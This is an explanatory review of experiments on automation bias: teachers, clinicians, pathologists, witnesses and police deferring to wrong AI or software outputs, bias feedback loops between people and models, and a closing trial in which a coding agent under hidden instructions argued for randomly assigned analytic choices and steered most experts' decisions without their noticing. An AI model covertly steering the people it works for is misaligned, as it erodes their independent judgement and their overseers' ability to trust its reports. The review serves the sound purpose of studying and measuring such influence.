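| Average distance from the fair grade | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
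| Lenient grade | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

For the harsh grade, more error remained under the AI label than under the human label. The adjusted difference was 0.30 points (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error that remained under the human label. The unadjusted difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For the lenient grade, the label made no statistically significant difference.

Monash Business School's press article, *AI blind spot*, describes the harsh result as a substantial fall in the likelihood of correction. However, the 22% refers to the size of the remaining error, not the share of teachers who failed to correct it. Nearly half of the original three-point error remained even when the grade came from a colleague, so the AI label added a fairly small amount to an already large error.

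Goulas and colleagues suggest that people take harshness as a sign of competence. They rely on ratings that teachers gave after grading, which the teachers may have given partly to justify a decision they had already made. The ratings are also hard to reconcile with the explanation, because teachers considered the AI less able than a human colleague in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh.

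### Warning people that the AI can be wrong

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the simplest remedy for deference, a warning, in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 samples. The suggestion was wrong for ten samples, all with the same 40:60 mixture of cells, and right for the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

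In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. On the ten samples where it was wrong, the error rates were:

- 13% among students who read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong
- 20% among students who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct
- 29% among students who received no information about its accuracy.

The first two messages contain the same information, and the difference between those groups was small enough to be due to chance. The first group differed statistically significantly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted samples.

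The second experiment replaced the percentage with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, the warning reduced the error rate on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI's help. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% with the warning and 35% without it, compared with 4% in the group that never had the AI's help.

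After the AI was removed, the warned group misclassified 15% of samples of the same kind, the unwarned group 24%, and the group that had never used the AI 6%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group that had never used it. This evidence is weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

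The limited effect of warnings makes sense if people already know that the AI makes mistakes. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed it more than the other students did. A general warning does not identify the wrong outputs. Here it did not make people reject correct advice more often, perhaps because the task was so easy.

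More demanding measures may work better. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies in a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*. According to Kahn and colleagues' account of the review, the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in the headline figures comes from how researchers calculated them. The table below shows what each figure counts and what they compared it with.

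| Study | What the figure measures | Basis for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Fall in diagnostic accuracy | Clinicians without AI | 11.3 points |
| Qazi and colleagues | Fall in reasoning score | Physicians with accurate advice | 11.6 points |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct judgements that became wrong after wrong advice | All assisted judgements | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong answer | All easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% public, 3.9% cadets |
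| Goulas and colleagues | Extra error left in a harsh grade | Same grade with a human label | 0.30 points out of 10 |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Wrong classifications | Samples on which the AI was wrong | 35% unwarned, 32% warned |

The rate of automation bias in the West Point data depends heavily on which rounds are used as the denominator. In the public sample, automation bias occurred in 9.0% of all the rounds counted and about 18% of the rounds with wrong advice. If participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, it occurred in about 35% of the wrong-advice rounds where they had first answered correctly. The corresponding figures for the cadets are 3.9%, 8% and about 10%. The last figure in each series is a rough estimate, but it is the closest to the chance that a wrong output will overturn a correct judgement.

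The timing of the advice may also matter. The cadets and pathologists first answered without help, whereas the participants in the tissue experiments saw the AI's suggestion with the sample. These participants may never have formed their own judgement, so the 35% may include people who did not look closely as well as people who changed their minds.

Deferring to a wrong output is easier to excuse when the output is hard to check. Pathologists cannot count every cell in a routine examination, so moving towards a model's estimate may be reasonable even if the estimate is wrong. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues excluded their harder rounds because one of the aircraft's identifying features was hidden. But people also deferred when outputs were easier to check. The teachers did so despite having a checklist of right and wrong answers, and people classifying tissue samples did so even though those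 who worked without the AI almost never made its mistake.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. Pathologists' reliance on the model, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience. Greater confidence in their unaided estimates was also associated with slightly lower reliance, but greater confidence during the assisted round was associated with higher reliance. In the teacher experiment, by contrast, the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology. Some of these subgroup differences could be due to chance, and knowing about technology is different from knowing how to judge the work.

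Medical knowledge may be little help when the case is unfamiliar. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment by Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients and saw outcomes that contradicted the classification, but they were no better than lay people at noticing the error and continued to believe in a treatment that did not work.

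Experts can also give a model too little weight, so a low rate of automation bias is not enough to show good judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions and on average did no better with them than without. They also treated the prediction and their own information as independent, although the two may come from the same X-ray.

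These experiments provide less evidence about workload and accountability. A ten-second countdown creates time pressure, but it doesn't reproduce a backlog of cases or a competing task. The participants also had little at stake. The teachers earned a charity donation of €0.50 for taking part, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course. A doctor who may have to answer for a missed cancer could check more carefully, or could defer to the AI for fear of liability, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid case. Vicente and Matute raised the second possibility but did not test it.

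### From the laboratory to daily work

Rosbach and colleagues' rate falls within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, which they see as some evidence that it applies more widely. The agreement may be partly accidental, because the share of all judgements that become negative consultations depends on how often the system is wrong and how often people are right without it, and both vary between studies. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which wrong advice from clinical systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That figure compares people with and without the wrong advice, so it depends less on how often a system errs.

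Errors were far more frequent in most of these experiments than they would be in a good working system. The advice was wrong in about half of the West Point rounds and in half of the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group, which gave participants reason to become suspicious. Kahn and colleagues report that Lyell and Coiera found automation bias was more common when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Daily users of a reliable tool may therefore accept a larger share of its errors than these participants did, although they would see fewer errors.

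Reliance can also grow with use. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples so that participants would not distrust it from the start. In their first experiment, the uninformed students followed its errors more often in the second half of the assisted samples than in the first. The task took about 15 minutes in the later experiments, whereas a tax reviewer may use the same model for years. A real system's accuracy may also change over that time, as it did in a trial with heart-sound recordings that Bihorac describes.

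Other features of the experiments could make deference look more common than it is. The pathologists had no clinical history or additional slides to consult and, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, may have worked less carefully than they would on real patients. They also saw on-screen explanations that may have increased their trust in the model. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure in real grading could push teachers either towards the AI or towards their own judgement.

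Applying one experiment's rate to another workplace is therefore risky. The tax office has 2,000 false positives among its 5,000 flagged returns. If reviewers upheld these at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, 166 honest taxpayers would face a case. The number would be 364 at the public's 18.2% and 700 at the 35% from the tissue experiment.

The office could measure its own rate by mixing files with known answers into the reviewers' normal work, attaching misleading scores to some of those files, and counting how many of the wrong scores the reviewers upheld. This would measure commission errors, as most of these experiments did. Among those, the tissue experiments came closest to measuring omission errors, because the AI marked some diseased samples as "negative", but it still displayed an explicit answer. To measure omission errors, the office would also have to plant fraudulent returns with no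 flag. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their automated aid failed to announce, so an office that tested only its flags could overlook a large part of the problem.

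## When a model's error and a person's expectation support each other

Most experiments on deference show a person a wrong output and record the decision that follows. In an investigation or a hospital, the same error may influence several people in turn. The output creates an expectation, which affects what people look for and how they interpret what they find, and their findings then seem to confirm the output. Someone who reads the file later may count a computer match, an expert opinion and a witness statement as three independent pieces of evidence, when the match influenced both the opinion and the statement.

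### Lookalikes in a large database

Face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. Its false-match rate, f, is the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly scores as a match. For a database of N faces,

expected false matches = N × f.

If the database holds ten million faces and f is one in a million, a search returns about ten convincing matches to strangers, whether or not the culprit is in the database. If the culprit is there and the software finds them, the police have about 11 matches, one of them right. If only half of all culprits are in the database, about one match in 21 is right across all searches.

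A false-match rate of one in a million applies to a single comparison, and this search makes ten million of them. People can easily mistake that rate for the chance that a match is wrong. With 10,000 faces, the same software would produce a false match in only about one search in 100. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more strangers who resemble the culprit.

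Fingerprint searches have the same problem. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) describes how examiners matched a print to the wrong man after the Madrid train bombings. The two prints were remarkably similar, and investigators found the pair only because a computer could search tens of millions of prints. An examiner who learned from smaller collections how similar two prints must be to count as a match would need a stricter standard for a search of that size.

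In police work, nobody knows the false-match rate f. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of US police forces, reports that facial recognition software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But nobody has independently tested it the way police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates. The rate also varies between groups. In federal tests in 2019, some programs were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as they were to misidentify White men, and the expected number of false matches rises by the same factor.

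### From a face match to a criminal charge

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri. After months without a suspect, transit detective Matthew Shute uploaded a still from a blurry video to a program that searches more than 250,000 local mug shots. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. The program's manual calls for high-quality images, and city policy warns officers not to base any decision on the results alone.

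The program returned several candidates, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent connection to the scene. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, called the program "a search engine that is determined to give you a result". A list of the closest faces looks much the same whether or not the attacker's face is in the database.

Eight months after the assault, officers showed Feldman photographs of six men, including Gatlin. Feldman had suffered a brain injury in the attack and told them he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives did not immediately accept this choice, and Feldman became unsure which of the two it was. A second detective encouraged him to picture both men in a stocking cap. When Feldman then chose Gatlin, the detective said "Okay!" and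 had him sign the photograph.

That signature was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint six days later. The complaint recorded that Gatlin "has been identified" but did not explain how. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In February 2024, a judge watched a recording of the line-up and excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute agreed in court that the steps used to identify Gatlin were not reliable.

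Even a properly run line-up would have added little evidence. Police usually suspect someone for a reason unrelated to their face, such as a phone signal near the scene, so a witness who recognises the suspect provides new evidence. Face recognition software selects a suspect because they resemble the culprit, and the witness then judges the same resemblance. The psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post that witnesses will of course pick a suspect found this way.

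The weight of a piece of evidence can be written as a ratio:

weight = P(evidence if the suspect is guilty) / P(evidence if the suspect is innocent)

When a witness picks the suspect, the new odds of guilt are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how often witnesses pick a guilty suspect divided by how often they pick an innocent one. Suppose the odds after the database search are 1 to 10, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 6% of the time, the ratio is 10, and the witness's choice raises the chance of guilt from 9% to 50%. But if the software chose the innocent suspect because he looks like the culprit, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time. The ratio is then 1.2, and the chance of guilt rises only to 11%.

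An expert who checks a face-recognition match is judging the same resemblance that the software found. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates in a theft case. Detroit police arrested Williams, who was innocent, partly because of her finding. She later testified in detail about his lips, his facial hair and "the thickness of his cheeks". Because the software selects faces for their similarity, an examiner who looks for shared features will usually find some.

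Evidence that does not depend on appearance can expose a mistaken face match, but only if investigators take it seriously. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a face match, although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. The arrest resembles the strong form of automation bias. By contrast, federal investigators who used face recognition after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 also gathered phone location data and social media posts.

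### How often police rely on a match alone

The Washington Post examined 23 police departments with detailed enough records and found that 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the departments' own policies. One officer's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper identified 75 departments that used the technology, so the proportion may be different elsewhere.

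The newspaper also identified eight wrongful arrests and concluded that basic steps such as checking alibis would probably have cleared most of the people before they were arrested. Seven of the eight were Black. These cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because few departments record their searches and police rarely disclose that they used the software. A wrongful arrest comes to light only if someone finds out about the match and proves it wrong.

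More cases have emerged since. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes how US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

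Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling did not decide whether the detective relied on the face recognition match alone, as Osorio alleges.

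Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* blames the police rather than the software, and the arrest of Jason Vernau in Miami supports this view. The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in a bank's video. But the bank had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500 on the day of a $36,000 fraud. Police wrongfully arrested him because they did not check his accounts or the time of the transaction.

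Better software would not have helped Vernau, but the size of a system's database, the quality of the images it accepts and the way it presents candidates all affect how likely an officer is to make a mistake. A department that buys a system knowing that its officers have little time to check the results shares responsibility for their mistakes.

### How a ranked list affects an examiner

Automated fingerprint systems return a ranked list of prints from a database, and a human examiner decides whether any matches the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim tested whether the ranking affects that decision. They gave 23 qualified examiners 160 crime-scene prints with lists of 10 or 20 candidates. They put the true match at or near the top of the list, put it at or near the bottom, or left it out. The examiners thought they were doing ordinary casework.

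Of the 55,200 comparisons, 1,832 included the true match, and examiners failed to identify it in 27.4% of those. The match's position in the list made no significant difference overall, with examiners missing 26.2% of matches at the top and 26.3% at the bottom. But they spent longest on the top candidate, and when they worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down.

Wrong identifications were rare but clustered at the top of the list. There were 49, and 37 of them may have been clerical slips, because the examiner had reported more than one match in the same list. In the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four wrong identifications, all of the first or second candidate when the true match was further down.

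This is some evidence that the ranking draws examiners towards a wrong print, but four cases are too few to measure how strong the effect is. The top candidates may also have been the most similar of the wrong prints, in which case examiners might have chosen them wherever they appeared in the list. The database held only about 3,000 people's prints, so it contained far fewer lookalikes than a national system would. In a separate experiment, changing the similarity scores beside the prints had no detectable effect.

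*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports a similar test with faces and 149 members of the public. Participants compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the face with the highest confidence score most similar to the criminal, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the face with the lowest. But the confidence scores did not affect whom they identified as the criminal.

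In the other task, each candidate had a randomly assigned personal history. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26% chose a man who had been in prison at the time of the crime, and 23% chose a man who had served in the military. This task used faces of Black men and the first used faces of White men, so the different results may not be due only to the type of information. Most participants also failed an attention check, which may explain why so many chose the man whose imprisonment gave him a perfect alibi.

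Every candidate from a mug-shot database has a police record, which could suggest guilt in much the same way. Gatlin was in the St. Louis database because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

A search list also lacks a safeguard found in a normal line-up. Police fill a line-up with people they know to be innocent, so a witness who guesses will usually pick one of them and reveal the mistake. Everyone on a search list is a possible suspect, so even a guess produces a suspect. In the simulated searches, 74% of participants identified an innocent man in the task with scores, and 57% in the task with personal histories.

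### Doctors who could see their patients recover

Witnesses and examiners seldom find out whether they were right, but the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Viñas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) saw the result of every decision and still failed to notice that an AI had classified patients wrongly. The two experiments, about an invented disease, included 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 patients. The AI had labelled half of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

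The labels had no bearing on recovery, which was equally likely in both groups. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, the chance was 70% with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
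|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients who received the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions produced data that seemed to support the AI's labels. Because the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Someone who compared only these overall recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To see the error, they would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients.

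The physicians' choices also made that comparison harder. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw little of what happened to that group without the drug. They overrated the drug for this group. They left about 13 of the "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and their average rating of the drug for that group was almost exactly right. Yet the labels harmed the "lowly sensitive" group most, since withholding the drug led to between six and seven fewer recoveries per physician.

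In the second experiment, the average physician treated 11 "lowly sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated. That was enough data to suggest that the drug made little difference, but physicians still rated it 47 out of 100 on average. This is probably because people notice patients who recover after taking a drug more than those who recover without it. Physicians treated more "highly sensitive" patients, so they would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in that group and eight in the other.

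Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly, which fits this explanation. But they may have given it more often because they already believed in it.

It is also unclear how much the AI itself mattered, because there was no comparison group that received the same labels from a person or worked without labels. An earlier version with members of the public did not attribute the labels to an AI and had similar results. In the first experiment, physicians' general attitudes to AI and their trust in this system had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

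Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading, which is that the physicians knew nothing about the disease and medical training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. That could justify treating more "highly sensitive" patients at first, but it is a weaker defence of the final ratings, because the physicians had by then seen 60 outcomes that did not support the labels. In a hospital, doctors would also know a patient's history and could consult colleagues, so the size of the effect may differ.

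### From people to a model and back to people

A model can also change the judgements people make before they see its answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this effect with 1,401 participants. In the main task, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, so anyone who answered "more sad" more than 50% of the time was biased.

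The experiment had three steps:

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets of faces each.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers.
3. Fifty new people judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer after each of their own, and could then change theirs.

A parallel chain replaced the network with people who had studied answers from the first group. The table shows how often each group answered "more sad". For the new people, it counts only the answers they gave before seeing their partner's.

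| | Chain with an AI | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, before they had a partner | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while they had a partner | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the AI chain, the new participants' bias grew with exposure, from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so they had learned the network's bias rather than just copied its answers. In the human chain, bias rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant.

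The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If the faces gave no useful information and 53% of the training labels were "more sad", a program that always answered "more sad" would be right 53% of the time. One that guessed "more sad" 53% of the time would be right only 50.2% of the time, so training favours the exaggerated answer.

Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on different labels. When the labels were random and 53% were "more sad", the network answered "more sad" every time. When the labels were correct except for 3% that had been switched to "more sad", it gave that answer 53% of the time. The people's answers were right only 63% of the time, and the network trained on them answered "more sad" at a rate between those two.

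The same could happen in the tax office. Suppose that reviewers disagree about careless bookkeeping and call it fraud in 55% of cases, and nothing in the files explains the difference. A model that must output either "fraud" or "honest" would learn to label all of it fraud. If it reported a probability instead, it could give 0.55 and preserve the reviewers' uncertainty, but a threshold of 0.5 would still label every case fraud.

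People's beliefs about their partner also mattered. Participants changed their answers 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when a person did. The rate was 17% when the AI was labelled as a person and 32% when people were labelled as an AI. The label thus accounted for most of the difference in immediate changes, but the bias that people learned over time depended on both the label and the answers themselves. In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, people were no more likely to change their answers for an AI than for a human analyst, so the label does not always have this effect.

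In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, giving each estimate before they saw an AI algorithm's answer. After they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points increased their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points.

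In one study, an accurate algorithm and a biased one influenced participants equally by the researchers' measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People who underestimate a biased system's influence are less likely to correct for it.

People also picked up bias from a commercial image generator. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. After seeing these images, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. The rate did not rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

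These experiments followed the bias from people to a model and then to new people, but did not train another model on the new people's answers, so it is unknown how much the bias would grow over repeated rounds or how long it lasts. Participants in the main task also had no correct answers to compare with their own. The first group's bias shrank with practice, from 56.7% in the opening block to 51.9% afterwards, so people may be able to correct a small bias when no system reinforces it.

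Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that the full loop already operates, because biased outputs affect human decisions, which later become training data. They cite hiring experiments in which people adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased system and resisted only when the bias was extreme. These experiments support the claim that a model's bias influences people's decisions, but they don't show that those decisions cause bias to compound across generations of models. Showing that would require tracing the decisions into later training data.

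### What intelligence analysts read and collect

Intelligence agencies hold far more reports than their analysts can read, and researchers are designing recommenders to choose the most relevant ones for each analyst. A recommender selects items without a specific request, as a news feed does. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) warns that such a system could distort both what analysts read and what agencies collect.

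A recommender needs a measure of relevance, and commercial ones mostly use clicks, reading time and similar behaviour. But analysts click on a report because of its title or its place near the top of the list, before they know whether it is useful. A recommender that treats each click as a sign of quality will show more reports of the same kind. It may also show them to other analysts, so that a whole team ends up reading about the same topic.

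What analysts read can then change what they believe is important, and so what they click on next. Their beliefs also influence what the agency collects. If a team has read mostly about one country's missile programme, it may request more satellite images of missile sites and fewer of ports. The new reports will mostly concern missiles, and even an unbiased recommender would then have little else to offer. This second loop is slower but harder to undo, because analysts cannot later read reports that nobody collected. It resembles the patrol problem, with requests for information taking the place of patrols.

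Stray illustrates the danger with Paul Pillar's account of intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Pillar compares analysts to people who must choose which rocks to look under. When policymakers kept asking about the same ones, the agencies concentrated on those and produced so many reports about them that the threat seemed larger than it was. The cause was political pressure rather than software, so the example shows that selective collection can mislead an agency, but not that a recommender would cause that selectivity.

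The proposed remedy is to give the system a measure of quality that does not come from clicks. Intelligence agencies already have scales for rating how well a report meets their analytic standards. People would use such a scale to rate a sample of the recommender's output. The agency would track the average rating over time and train a second model to predict how people would rate each new report. The recommender could then use these predictions when choosing what to show. YouTube and Facebook do something similar with user surveys.

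Stray accepts that skilled raters are expensive and that their ratings would be few compared with clicks. He also accepts that nobody has settled who should do the rating or exactly what they should assess. Letting analysts adjust the recommender themselves is cheaper, but few users of commercial systems change their settings, and analysts would first have to notice the bias.

The predicted ratings are also a kind of pseudo-label, so errors could recur if the agency trained later models on them without enough new human ratings. Raters would also need to see some reports the recommender had ranked low, just as the tax office needs to audit some unflagged returns. Even that would not reveal gaps in collection, which the agency could find only by gathering some information outside its current priorities.

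The argument's main weakness is a lack of direct evidence. Stray presents no measurements from an intelligence agency. Many simulations of recommenders show users reading a narrower range of material over time, but they typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. Studies of real users find that heavier use of digital media tends to go with political polarisation, but this correlation does not prove that recommenders cause it. When researchers paid people to stop using social media for several weeks, polarisation fell in some settings and rose in others.

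Unlike people scrolling through a news feed, analysts have assigned questions, supervisors and a duty to consider contrary information, any of which could weaken the feedback loop. An agency could test this by randomly assigning teams to a recommender trained on clicks or one trained on quality ratings, and comparing what the teams read, what they asked others to collect and how often their conclusions proved correct. The test would have to run long enough for newly collected information to reach the teams.

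## AI agents that make the analyst's choices

Most of the experiments described so far had a correct answer, such as the patient's disease or the identity of an aircraft. Many steps in a data analysis have several reasonable options and no correct one. AI agents, language models that can open files and write and run code, now often carry out whole analyses. Someone who lets the agent choose between the options makes no mistake that a reviewer could point to, but the choices can still determine the conclusion.

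### One dataset, several defensible answers

Suppose the imaginary tax office offers businesses free bookkeeping advice, and will extend the scheme if it raises declared income by at least 3%. Ninety small businesses and ten large ones enrol, and each group earns half of their combined income. An analyst compares them with similar businesses outside the scheme.

| Enrolled businesses | Declared income before the scheme, compared with similar businesses | After the scheme | Change |
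|---|---|---|---|
| 90 small | 3% higher | 5% higher | +2 points |
| 10 large | 5% lower | Equal | +5 points |

The analyst first needs a comparison method. One option uses the gap after the scheme, which makes sense if the earlier gap was temporary, for example because large businesses sought advice after a bad year and would have recovered anyway. The other option, difference-in-differences, uses the change in the gap and assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. Nobody can check either assumption directly, because nobody knows what these businesses would have declared without the advice.

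The analyst also has to decide whether to count every business equally, which suits an office that wants to help the typical trader, or every pound equally, which suits one that wants more revenue.

| Estimated effect | Every business counts equally | Every pound counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after the scheme | 4.5%: extend | 2.5%: stop |
| Change in the gap | 2.3%: stop | 3.5%: extend |

The first figure, for example, is 90% of 5 plus 10% of 0. Changing either choice alone reverses the recommendation, but changing both restores it. The analyst could also pick a different outcome, such as tax paid, or a different sample, such as only the businesses that stayed open all year.

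Human researchers differ widely when they face such choices. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a later analysis linked their results to their prior views on immigration.

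### Measuring influence when no answer is wrong

Following an agent on such a choice is not a commission error, because neither option is wrong. The usual measures of reliance, which depend on ground truth, therefore do not apply. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, got around this by tossing a coin to decide which of two defensible options an agent would favour. If analysts make up their own minds, the coin should make no difference to what they choose. For a choice between options A and B,

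effect of the agent = P(analyst chooses A if the agent favours A) − P(analyst chooses A if the agent favours B).

An analyst who ignores the agent will still match its side half the time. If the coin lands each way equally often, the share of choices that match the agent is 50% plus half of this effect.

### The coin-toss trial

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect something had. They worked with Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the trial. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. Each analyst had to make five decisions, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists with their options.

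| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

*现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, notes that each of the four analytic choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. For each choice, a separate coin toss decided which side the agent would argue for. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed against it.

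Across four analytic decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. Unless some analysts deliberately went against the agent, it determined about 72% of these choices, and analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless.

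Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed with them. On most decisions (77%), the agent had stated its preference before the analyst took a position. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence.

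The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much smaller. The side it favoured shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). That p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the effect could be negligible or large. Analysts were also 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured that policy, but this was not significant either.

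The four earlier choices may have mattered more. The coin tosses for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice on the recommendation and still reach a conclusion that depended on its earlier suggestions. The 82% is less certain than the 86% because this analysis was exploratory and the sample was small.

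### What the analysts said afterwards

When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Yet they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had always followed the agent were as confident as the other analysts.

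Justifications that don't mention the agent are weak evidence that the analysts were unaware of its influence. People who justify a choice normally give their reasons, and someone persuaded by an argument will naturally repeat it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a manager who reads the report can't tell from the justifications that the agent supplied the reasoning.

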